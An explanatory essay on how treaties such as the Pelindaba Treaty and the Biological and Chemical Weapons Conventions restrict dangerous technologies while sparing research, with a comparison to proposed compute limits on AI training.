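# Restricting dangerous technologies by international agreement without halting scientific research

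## The difference between restricting research and restricting its applications

International agreements on dangerous technologies are treaties, and some less formal arrangements, in which states promise to limit what they do with a technology that could cause great harm. Most concern weapons. Others concern drugs, whaling or experiments in the open ocean, and researchers have recently drafted agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Negotiators of almost every such agreement face the difficulty that the knowledge that makes the harm possible also serves medicine, industry or curiosity, and few governments want to give that up.

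An application restriction forbids making, holding or using a product of knowledge but leaves the study behind it free. A research restriction forbids or limits gaining the knowledge itself, whether by experiment, calculation, publication or teaching. States have mostly responded to dangerous technologies with application restrictions. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that none of these agreements tried to stop the spread of the chemistry or the engines behind the weapons. The signatories limited what their militaries could build or how they could use it.

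Some treaty law does restrict research. Under the *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (the Pelindaba Treaty, 1996), in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' copy, each party undertakes not to "conduct research on", develop, make, stockpile or possess any nuclear explosive device. The treaty leaves peaceful nuclear science free and commits the parties to promoting it. But its definition covers explosive devices "irrespective of the purpose", so the ban includes research on nuclear charges for civil engineering, such as digging a harbour.

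The Pelindaba Treaty legally binds only states that have ratified it, known as states parties; signing it is not enough. African states began signing the treaty in April 1996, but it entered into force only in July 2009, after the twenty-eighth state had ratified it. A party can withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Verification is how parties to a treaty gain justified confidence that the others are complying. Under the Pelindaba Treaty, nuclear material is checked more closely than research. Every party must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for material such as uranium and plutonium and check that nobody diverts it from peaceful work to explosives. A physicist who worked on a bomb design with a computer and no nuclear material would break the treaty, but the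 routine checks would probably miss the violation. A complaint from another party can bring inspectors with access to all relevant information and places, but the accused state first has thirty days to explain itself to the complainant and then forty-five more to explain itself to the treaty's commission. Some other treaties allow a faster procedure called a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit any site at short notice at another party's request.

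### From basic research to use

The *Frascati Manual 2015* gives standard definitions for the early stages. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote them so that governments could measure their spending on science. Basic research is done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to produce new products or processes or to improve old ones. For a dangerous technology, the later stages are testing, production, possession and finally use.

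A treaty can restrict a weapon at any stage from research through production to use in war, and Lamberth and Scharre include this whole range in their definition of arms control. Bans on landmines and cluster munitions cover development, production and stockpiling, but leave the underlying technology open to everyone. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, let both sides make the weapons it covered and capped how many each could have. The Hague Convention of 1907 restricted only use, forbidding the bombardment of undefended cities while leaving states free to own bombers. Lamberth and Scharre place the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty near the research end, as an effort to keep states from the technology behind the weapon. However, the preamble to the Pelindaba Treaty recalls that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises a right to research nuclear energy for peaceful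 purposes.

The OECD warns that the order in which it lists the stages does not imply a sequence, because development work can inform basic research and basic research can lead directly to a product. Even under a ban on production, permitted research may therefore be close to producing the banned product. A ban on research "for" a weapon does not cover basic research, because basic researchers by definition have no such aim and may not even know that the application exists. To restrict basic research, negotiators would have to forbid a specific subject or method regardless of the scientist's intent.

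Testing can be either research or application. The OECD counts a prototype as research and development if engineers build it to try out a technical concept that may well fail, but not a pre-production unit built to obtain a certificate. Weapons tests divide in much the same way, since firing a new design for the first time teaches its designers something, while firing an old one again mostly confirms that it still works. A treaty against testing therefore partly restricts research, even if its drafters think of it as a limit on weapons.

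### Four ways of drawing the line

Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree. States that want to curb a costly arms competition do not want to lose the valuable civilian uses. The usual term for knowledge, material or equipment that serves both peaceful and harmful ends is dual use. A treaty on dual-use technology has to define what it forbids, and there are four common ways to do this. To see how they differ, suppose that a group of states fears a sleeping gas strong enough to disable a crowd, and that hospitals need closely related gases for surgery.

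The states could draw the line by purpose, banning anyone from making or keeping a sleeping gas for use against people who have not consented to it. Anaesthetists could carry on as before. Such a rule is called a general-purpose criterion. It bans an item according to the purpose it is held for, so it also covers gases not yet discovered. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers takes a similar approach. It prohibits states from employing laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre see this as a way to avoid having to predict how a technology will develop, and judged in 2023 that the ban had worked so far. The weakness is that purpose is hard to observe, since a hospital and a barracks may hold identical cylinders of gas.

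The states could instead list items and quantities, for example by barring any laboratory from holding more than fifty grams of any of the twelve gases in an annex. An inspector can check that with a scale, and a chemist knows exactly what is allowed. But any other gas is lawful until somebody adds it to the annex. States met this problem in the First World War. They had earlier outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, in its first large-scale use of the gas, and the letter of the rule permitted it.

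An agreement that draws the line by stage of work might let laboratories make and study sleeping gas indoors but ban anyone from releasing it in the open air. Most of the research could continue, but scientists could not learn things they can't find out without releasing the gas outdoors, such as how it drifts in wind. A military planner would want to know that, and a specialist in industrial accidents might too.

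If states drew the line by scale, they would cap the size of an activity regardless of what it produces. For example, they could require a permit for any plant whose chemical reactors have a combined volume above a thousand litres. Inspectors would only need to measure the reactors, whereas a quantity limit would require them to identify the gas. The cap would also apply to fertiliser makers with no interest in producing sleeping gas.

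Actual agreements often mix these methods, and many add a research exemption, which lets scientists do what the treaty otherwise forbids if they meet certain conditions. The fifty grams in the invented annex would become a research exemption if the general rule were a total ban and a licensed laboratory could hold that much for study. An exemption leaves scientists in a weaker position than an application restriction, which never makes their research unlawful. With an exemption, the research is unlawful until they meet the conditions, and someone else usually decides whether they have.

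### How AI models are trained

Developers build modern AI models by deep learning. They collect a very large body of text, images or other data and feed it through a network of simple processing units, whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its output. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on selected examples and rewarding good outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

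Compute is the processing power used to build or run an AI system, and it is often measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition close to this one in its draft treaty, but some other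 drafters define the term differently.

AI development does not divide neatly into research and development stages. A chemist can learn a good deal about a gas from one gram of it. AI developers also learn from small trial runs, but they have to train a full-size model to find out for certain whether a new method works at that size, and the weights produced by that experiment are also the finished product.

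That is one reason to consider setting limits by scale. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. The upper limit is about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. It is also below the compute used to train two well-known models of that year, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), so developers could keep using those models but could not train new ones with as much compute. However, a cap on training leaves a gap because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

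### Three questions for each case

Whether a restriction spared science depends on what happened in practice as well as how the restriction was written. For every case, it is useful to ask whether legitimate research continued, whether the restriction held, and whether anyone could check compliance.

"Without halting research" can mean two things. In the weak sense, people still train in the field, publish and make discoveries. In the strong sense, no legitimate project is lost. A restriction may meet the weak sense but not the strong one. Under the fifty-gram limit on sleeping gas, the chemistry of anaesthetics would almost certainly survive, but a team that needed two hundred grams for a safety study would have to abandon it. It is also much harder to establish that no legitimate project was lost. One abandoned project is enough to refute the claim, but projects that nobody proposed because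 everyone knew the rule would not appear in the record.

The weak sense is also imprecise, because whether a restriction counts as halting research in a field depends on how broadly the field is defined. African states that gave up research on nuclear explosives kept the field if it is defined as nuclear physics, but not if it is defined as the physics of nuclear explosives.

Making a restriction hold and making it verifiable can both hinder the research it was meant to spare, partly because the easiest thing to check is often not the thing people fear. Lamberth and Scharre explain that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, even though the real concern was nuclear warheads, because a rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. As a result, countries also gave up some conventional missiles. A research rule designed for easy inspection would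 likewise block harmless experiments.

Inspection also exposes secrets. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that transparency can reassure one state about another's compliance but may also show it military weaknesses to exploit. A laboratory has unpublished results and commercial methods to protect, and its managers may drop a project rather than open it to outsiders.

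Inspections can also help science. A state that can send inspectors to its neighbour's reactor has less reason to demand that the neighbour close it. The Pelindaba Treaty's bargain, which allows peaceful nuclear work under safeguards, depends on this. It works only if the permitted research does not itself weaken the restriction.

In AI, further research might weaken a limit on the scale of training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and their draft agreement requires no monitoring below that level. The past rate may not continue, and a single advance can exceed it. They report that the transformer, the network design behind most current models, alone cut the compute needed by a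 factor of 7.2. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as scale. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here, because limiting only compute or only algorithms would let capabilities grow through the other.

They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restriction might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". That would satisfy the weak sense for science as a whole, but might not for machine learning. The strong sense would not be met if the rule stopped even one harmless project.

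## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to make or keep biological weapons but sets no limit on biological research. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, and 189 states had joined by May 2025. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of these weapons in war, but states could still build and store them, and most parties reserved the right to use them in retaliation. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Goldblat, 1997) describes the 1972 treaty as the first to abolish an entire category of arms.

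### What Article I forbids

The core of the treaty is a single sentence in Article I, reproduced by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). It lists what each party undertakes "never in any circumstance" to do. The quoted words rule out keeping an arsenal for retaliation. The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1971, as recorded in CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, did not contain them, and the negotiators added them within the next eight weeks.

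The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. It doesn't list use because the Geneva Protocol already covered it, but the parties agreed in 1996 that use would also breach the convention.

The acts apply to "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". Toxins are poisons that organisms make, and the phrase also covers synthetic copies. Article I does not list specific diseases, so it covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or created.

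The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents only "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. A ban on all microbes would close hospital laboratories. Under the criterion, a laboratory may hold a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but not in a quantity far larger than the testing could need. Goldblat points out that the parties have never agreed on what quantity is excessive. They also do not have to declare what they hold. Inspectors can account for uranium by weight, but Goldblat considers that method impracticable for biological agents, which a state can quickly produce in significant quantities once it has developed them.

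The convention allows biological agents only for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. According to Goldblat, the negotiators took "prophylactic" to mean medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, and does not permit a state to hold agents for deterrence or retaliation. Nobody defined "other peaceful purposes", though Goldblat assumes that they include scientific experiments.

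The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It does not repeat the exception for protective work, an omission that became important in 2001.

The convention does not list research among the acts it forbids. A scientist may study how a pathogen causes disease, publish the results and teach them. Article I indirectly restricts some hostile research, because a state that kept cultures for weapons experiments would have no peaceful justification for holding them. It does much less to restrict work that needs no cultures, such as calculations or a review of published papers.

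### The research clause in the British draft

Britain's draft of 10 July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) prints in full, would have forbidden parties to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents. Basic research would have remained free. The draft did not mention development, whereas the final treaty bans development and does not mention research. Between 1969 and 1971, the negotiators therefore moved the start of the ban from research to development, one stage closer to the finished weapon.

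The government said little in public about the change. In November 1971 Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the final text stemmed from a Soviet redraft made that March. In his written answer, recorded in Hansard as *HC Deb 19 November 1971 vol 826 cc232-3W* (1971), he said the main differences from the British version were an express ban on use and a procedure for complaints about use. He added that Britain's major effort in the year's negotiations had been to cover use, but he did not mention research.

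American policy probably made the clause harder to keep. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the accompanying *National Security Decision Memo* (1969) committed the government to international efforts to limit biological programmes to "defensive research and development only". The United States meant to keep studying these agents for defence, and under the clause it would have had to show that none of this work was aimed at production. At a meeting in late October 1969, its own officials had sent a policy paper back for revision, partly to clarify how offensive research differed from defensive research, according to the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

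Goldblat suggests that the treaty may omit research because work on civilian agents is hard to distinguish from military work, whether defensive or offensive, but he cites no document from the negotiations. The historian John Walker, drawing on British government archives, devotes a chapter of *Britain and Disarmament* (2016) to the dropped clause. He treats it as a real question whether the treaty still prohibits offensive research, as Britain had intended in 1968. Goldblat's explanation is the most plausible, but it is incomplete, because the negotiators kept a test of purpose for agents, where purpose is also hard to observe.

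### The promise of scientific exchange

Article X obliges the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and to carry out the treaty in a way that avoids hampering economic and technological development. However, Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Goldblat finds the two articles hard to reconcile, because nearly everything a vaccine maker might import is dual use.

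A group of industrialised countries, the Australia Group, responded by coordinating restrictions on exports. Supporters say that the controls complement the convention because they can stop a sale when there is particular concern about diversion to weapons. Critics call them discriminatory because they fall mainly on developing countries. The controls can prevent a researcher from importing equipment even for research that Article I permits, and Article X has done little to make up for this. Goldblat thinks that a disarmament treaty can hardly be an effective instrument for scientific cooperation. At their 1996 review conference, the parties acknowledged that the gap between rich and poor countries in biotechnology was growing.

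### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and was one of the three governments chosen to keep its official copies. It declared that it had no biological weapons, which Goldblat notes was untrue. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and used it to expand their weapons programme. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, told the US Congress in 1998 that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons at the programme's height. This is one insider's estimate, given after he had emigrated, but the programme would still be the largest known if the true number were half that.

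In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military microbiology facility in the city, but could not inspect it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, took a team to Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to work out where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak.

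*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the city, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern, and the team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air.

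President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty, and ordered it to stop. In September of that year, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits, but Russia never opened its military biological sites and the arrangement lapsed within a few years. NTI therefore writes in its overview of the convention that the Soviet Union "supposedly" closed the programme.

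France had foreseen the problem. In November 1971, according to CBW Events, its representative told the United Nations that a treaty without international control was an "extremely dangerous precedent". France banned biological weapons by its own law in 1972 but did not join the treaty until 1984. During those about twelve years, the Soviet Union prepared such weapons despite having joined the treaty.

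The Soviet Union made anthrax for use in war, which violates Article I however it is read. The purpose test helped it hide the program, since Biopreparat could point to real medical work at its institutes, but the larger weakness was that the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. A party that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States questioned Moscow directly about Sverdlovsk but never filed a complaint. The British research clause would probably have made no difference, because a government willing to secretly break a ban on production would have broken a ban on research too.

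### American biodefence and the meaning of "protective"

Three secret American projects presented a harder legal case. The *New York Times* journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed them on 4 September 2001 in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. In Clear Vision, contractors for the Central Intelligence Agency tested copies of a Soviet biological bomblet to learn how it performed. In Bacchus, a Defense Department agency built a small production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. In Jefferson, military intelligence officials planned to recreate an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine would work against it.

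The government said all three were defensive and therefore lawful. A country cannot tell whether its vaccines and detectors will work unless it knows which threats they must counter. No evidence emerged that anyone meant to use the results in an attack. The government's reading of "protective" covers studying threats as well as making masks.

Critics could answer from the text. The negotiators' examples of protective work were all defensive equipment, not copies of enemy weapons. Clear Vision also fell under the second paragraph of Article I, on weapons and means of delivery, which has no express exception for protective purposes. The United States had taken a strict view of that paragraph in its dispute with Switzerland, which reserved the right to decide what counted as a weapon. Goldblat reports that the United States held that the ban covered items whose design showed either that they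 could have no use other than the prohibited one or that they were intended to be capable of it. A working copy of a bomblet seems to fit that description.

The government's best reply is that the paragraph covers equipment designed for "hostile purposes", and that the makers of a test model have no such purpose. That reply makes the argument depend on intention again, and it gives any government a defence for building a prototype if it says the prototype is for study. Jefferson is easier to justify, because a small sample used to test a vaccine fits the exception in the first paragraph. Clear Vision is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the text.

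The United States made matters worse by leaving Clear Vision out of the yearly declarations about biodefence work that the parties exchange to reassure one another. A foreign government that discovered the project could not have distinguished it from the early stages of a weapons programme. Because the purpose test gives defensive research wide freedom, it works badly when states hide that research from each other.

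### The verification protocol and later efforts

Governments had spent the previous decade trying to add the missing checks. Pearson's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* traces the effort to 1991, when the parties met after the Gulf War and asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993. A special conference in September 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare certain biological sites and accept visits and investigations. It resembled the inspection system for chemical weapons in some respects.

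On 25 July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper disclosures, the American ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that his government would not support the text. He said that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The other delegations knew that Washington disliked the draft, but according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), few states expected the United States to reject the negotiating format as well. The talks, which required consensus, ended without a protocol.

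The two American objections, that the inspections would be too weak and that they would be too intrusive, can both be true in biology. A visitor to a declared vaccine plant might see valuable trade secrets and learn nothing about an undeclared weapons laboratory elsewhere. Supporters of the protocol could argue that, even if it missed some violators, declarations and visits would give suspicious governments a way to ask questions and would make a large hidden programme harder to run. No one has tested either prediction, because no comparable system has ever operated for biological weapons.

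The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when their Ninth Review Conference created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its topics. They asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the next review conference. The brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) gives 2027 as the date of that conference.

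In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would analyse or who would run it. Software might help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, but it could not supply information that states have no duty to hand over. An AI system would therefore need states to accept new obligations to declare sites and activities, which made up much of the 2001 protocol. Goldblat's objection that nobody can verify an intention would also still apply.

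In late 2026, 25 years after the protocol failed, the convention still had no verification system, and states were still discussing what new measures should cover. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026), published in September, described the convention as facing "a defining test". *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reported the same month that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research was holding discussions on how science could support the treaty, from expert advice to practical tools. In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that any new measures must also deal with AI-enabled risks and with threats to agriculture and materiel.

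### The burden on science

Biological research continued to advance under the treaty, with genetic engineering, genome sequencing and gene editing all developed after 1972. The United States also converted former biological warfare facilities into medical research centres, and Goldblat notes that the country kept small quantities of agents for defensive laboratory work. The convention does not require scientists to obtain a licence or forbid any experiment by name, so it would stop only projects whose materials had no peaceful justification.

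Article IV obliges each party to enforce the ban at home but leaves the method to its government. The United States made biological weapons a crime in 1989 and added much stricter rules after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it an offence to possess an agent without a peaceful justification. Unlike the treaty, it named "bona fide research" as one of the acceptable reasons. It also barred certain people from handling listed pathogens, known as select agents. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories holding these agents to register and their staff to pass security checks.

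*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers published before and after the laws on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the rules, as a control. After 2002, the numbers of papers and authors rose, and new authors entered the field at a faster rate. More institutions took part, and they collaborated more. American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola, but fewer on the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

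They found that authors left the select-agent field at a higher rate than before, with no such increase in the control group. They also found that each paper required roughly two to five times as much research funding as before.

The security rules may not explain all of that increase. Congress greatly enlarged biodefence budgets at the same time, and researchers may have spent the new money on buildings, equipment or less productive projects, which would have raised costs even without extra paperwork. The new funding may also have increased the number of papers enough to hide losses that the rules caused. Publication counts also leave out scientists who never applied to work with anthrax because the security checks deterred them. The study therefore shows only that research continued under the laws, at a higher cost.

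Its results are also weak evidence of the convention's own effects. The treaty had been in force in the United States for 26 years when Congress passed the first of the two laws, and the anthrax letters would have given Congress a strong reason to act even without a treaty. The convention has therefore probably hindered research hardly at all in the United States, and somewhat more in countries where export controls delay or block supplies. Later rules on [hazardous experiments](#) restrict research more directly, because they apply to what scientists do in the laboratory whatever their purpose.

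## The Chemical Weapons Convention: small quantities for research, under inspection

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, but it also provides for inspections. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 states parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague collects their declarations and sends inspectors to check them. The treaty also limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals scientists may make.

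### The purpose test and the three schedules

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. Under the general-purpose criterion in Article II, toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by NACWC, the Indian agency that carries out the treaty, describes the quantity test as protection against abuse of the intention test. A government can lie about its plans, but it will struggle to justify holding far more of a chemical than its stated purpose requires.

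Article II permits the use of toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, including research and industrial, agricultural, medical and pharmaceutical work. States may also use them to develop protection against chemical weapons, for military purposes that do not involve poisoning anyone, such as fuelling rockets, and for law enforcement. Law enforcement includes riot control, so police may use riot control agents on a crowd, but Article I forbids their use as a method of warfare.

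The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must check. The ban is not limited to the listed chemicals. According to the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, negotiators sorted chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value. Schedule 1 holds those with the closest links to weapons and the fewest other uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

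Above certain thresholds, states must declare plants that make, process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals and plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals. They must also declare plants that make large amounts of many unlisted organic chemicals, because those plants might be able to switch to making weapons. Declared plants may have to admit inspectors for routine inspections, even if they have never handled a listed chemical.

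### How much a laboratory may make

For most chemicals, the convention is an application restriction, and a chemist with a peaceful purpose may make as much as that purpose needs. Schedule 1 chemicals are under a ban with a research exemption. Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bans making, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using them except for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This list omits industrial and agricultural purposes, which Article II permits in general.

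No country may hold more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time for these purposes, or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. Within that ceiling, the limits depend on where the work takes place and what it is for.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | Declaration to the OPCW and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | 1 tonne, the national ceiling | Required |
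| One other site for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Required |
| Other approved sites | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg per site | Required |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g per laboratory | Not required |

The Convention also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the total volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check these limits without judging anyone's intentions.

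Suppose three sites in one country want to make a Schedule 1 chemical. One is a university laboratory that plans to make 40 grams a year to study how the chemical acts on nerves. The laboratory does not have to declare this work to the OPCW, and the OPCW does not routinely inspect it. Its own government may be stricter. Canada, for instance, has a licensing system for Schedule 1 chemicals, set out in regulations published by Justice Canada.

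A company that plans to make 2 kilograms of a Schedule 1 chemical a year for hospitals needs its government's approval. The government must send the OPCW the site's name, location and technical description at least 180 days before work begins, and agree inspection procedures with the OPCW before the site opens. At least 90 days before each year starts, the government declares how much the company expects to make, when and why. Within 90 days of the year's end, it reports how much the company made, used, stored and shipped. Inspectors check that the site makes only the declared chemicals, that nobody diverts them, and that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

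A defence laboratory plans to make 8 kilograms of a Schedule 1 chemical a year to test gas masks. It may do so only if it is the one protective site that the country is allowed outside the single small-scale facility. It has much the same duties as the hospital supplier, but its government must also report the production methods. To make 12 kilograms, it would have to move the work to the single small-scale facility. Even if it made only 40 grams, it would have to be declared, because the exemption for small amounts excludes protective work. The United States is stricter. Its federal regulation *15 C.F.R. Part 712* bars private laboratories from making any Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes.

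The Chemical Weapons Convention allows defensive research but requires governments to disclose any production of chemical warfare agents. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable rule, and the United States kept defensive projects such as Clear Vision secret.

Exempting university laboratories reduces paperwork but leaves some risk, as would proposals to leave small AI training runs unmonitored. An exempt laboratory could make the tiny amount needed for a murder, but a government could hardly build a military stockpile this way, because more than ten thousand laboratories would have to work at the limit to make a single tonne.

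### The saxitoxin amendment

Saxitoxin is a nerve poison made by some algae and bacteria. It builds up in shellfish and can paralyze or kill people who eat them, so food safety laboratories test for it. They need small samples of known strength, called calibration standards, to check that their tests are accurate. Saxitoxin is also on Schedule 1. Under the original rules, a laboratory could not import any amount until both governments had given the OPCW 30 days' notice, and the buyer could not pass any of it on to a third country.

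Scientists at a 1998 seminar told the OPCW that they urgently needed a way to get new calibration standards on time. They also reported that supplies of radioactively labelled saxitoxin had effectively ceased. Researchers needed it for tests that might replace the standard test on live mice, and for work on treating shellfish poisoning.

The parties added a paragraph to the annex, effective from 31 October 1999. Governments now need only notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer when the transfer is of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. American regulations require importers to give their own government 45 days' notice of other Schedule 1 chemicals but only three days' notice of these small amounts of saxitoxin.

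The old rule was badly matched to the risk. A research laboratory could make almost 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without declaring it, but had to wait 30 days to import 5 milligrams. The amendment removed the delay only for one toxin, and only when it is for medical or diagnostic use. A biologist who imports 5 milligrams of that toxin to study nerve cells still has to wait 30 days, and so does a hospital that needs any other Schedule 1 chemical.

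Later publications are good evidence that saxitoxin research survived. *Results of a Saxitoxin Proficiency Test Including Characterization of Reference Material* describes a European project, run from 2012 to 2014, in which laboratories compared their measurements of saxitoxin and three other kinds of toxin. For *Detection of paralytic shellfish toxins and tetrodotoxins in shellfish*, researchers bought certified saxitoxin standards from a Spanish company and tested shellfish collected between 2016 and 2024. These papers can't show how many projects scientists dropped in the late 1990s, but at least some work was held up, so the convention did not spare every legitimate project.

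The OPCW's scientific advisers took a stricter view of ricin, a poison from the castor plant. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (1999) reported their conclusion that ricin belonged on Schedule 1 because its only uses were in very small quantities for research. They noted that medical applications had not developed as quickly as predicted and might never do so. They may well have been right, but the lack of medical uses is weak evidence for the controls, because the controls themselves may discourage people from developing such uses.

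### Declared stockpiles and the war in Syria

States that declared chemical weapons had to destroy them under inspection. The United States finished last, in 2023, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* credits the OPCW with overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment, gives the total as 72,304 tons. No comparable disarmament took place under the Biological Weapons Convention.

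Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In 2014 other countries helped to remove the declared chemicals, all of which were later destroyed. But President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW found that they had used sarin and chlorine, and by January 2026 its investigators had named the perpetrators in seven Syrian cases.

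Chlorine is a common industrial chemical and is on none of the schedules. The purpose test makes it illegal as a weapon, but routine declarations and inspections do not cover it. Adding chlorine to a schedule would subject a large, ordinary industry to new checks and would do little to stop an army from buying some.

The failure over sarin was different, because sarin was on Schedule 1 and Syria had hidden part of its programme. Defence24 reports that the OPCW has raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014, of which 19 remained open in September 2026. Inspectors could not settle them while the government that had made the declaration also controlled access to the sites.

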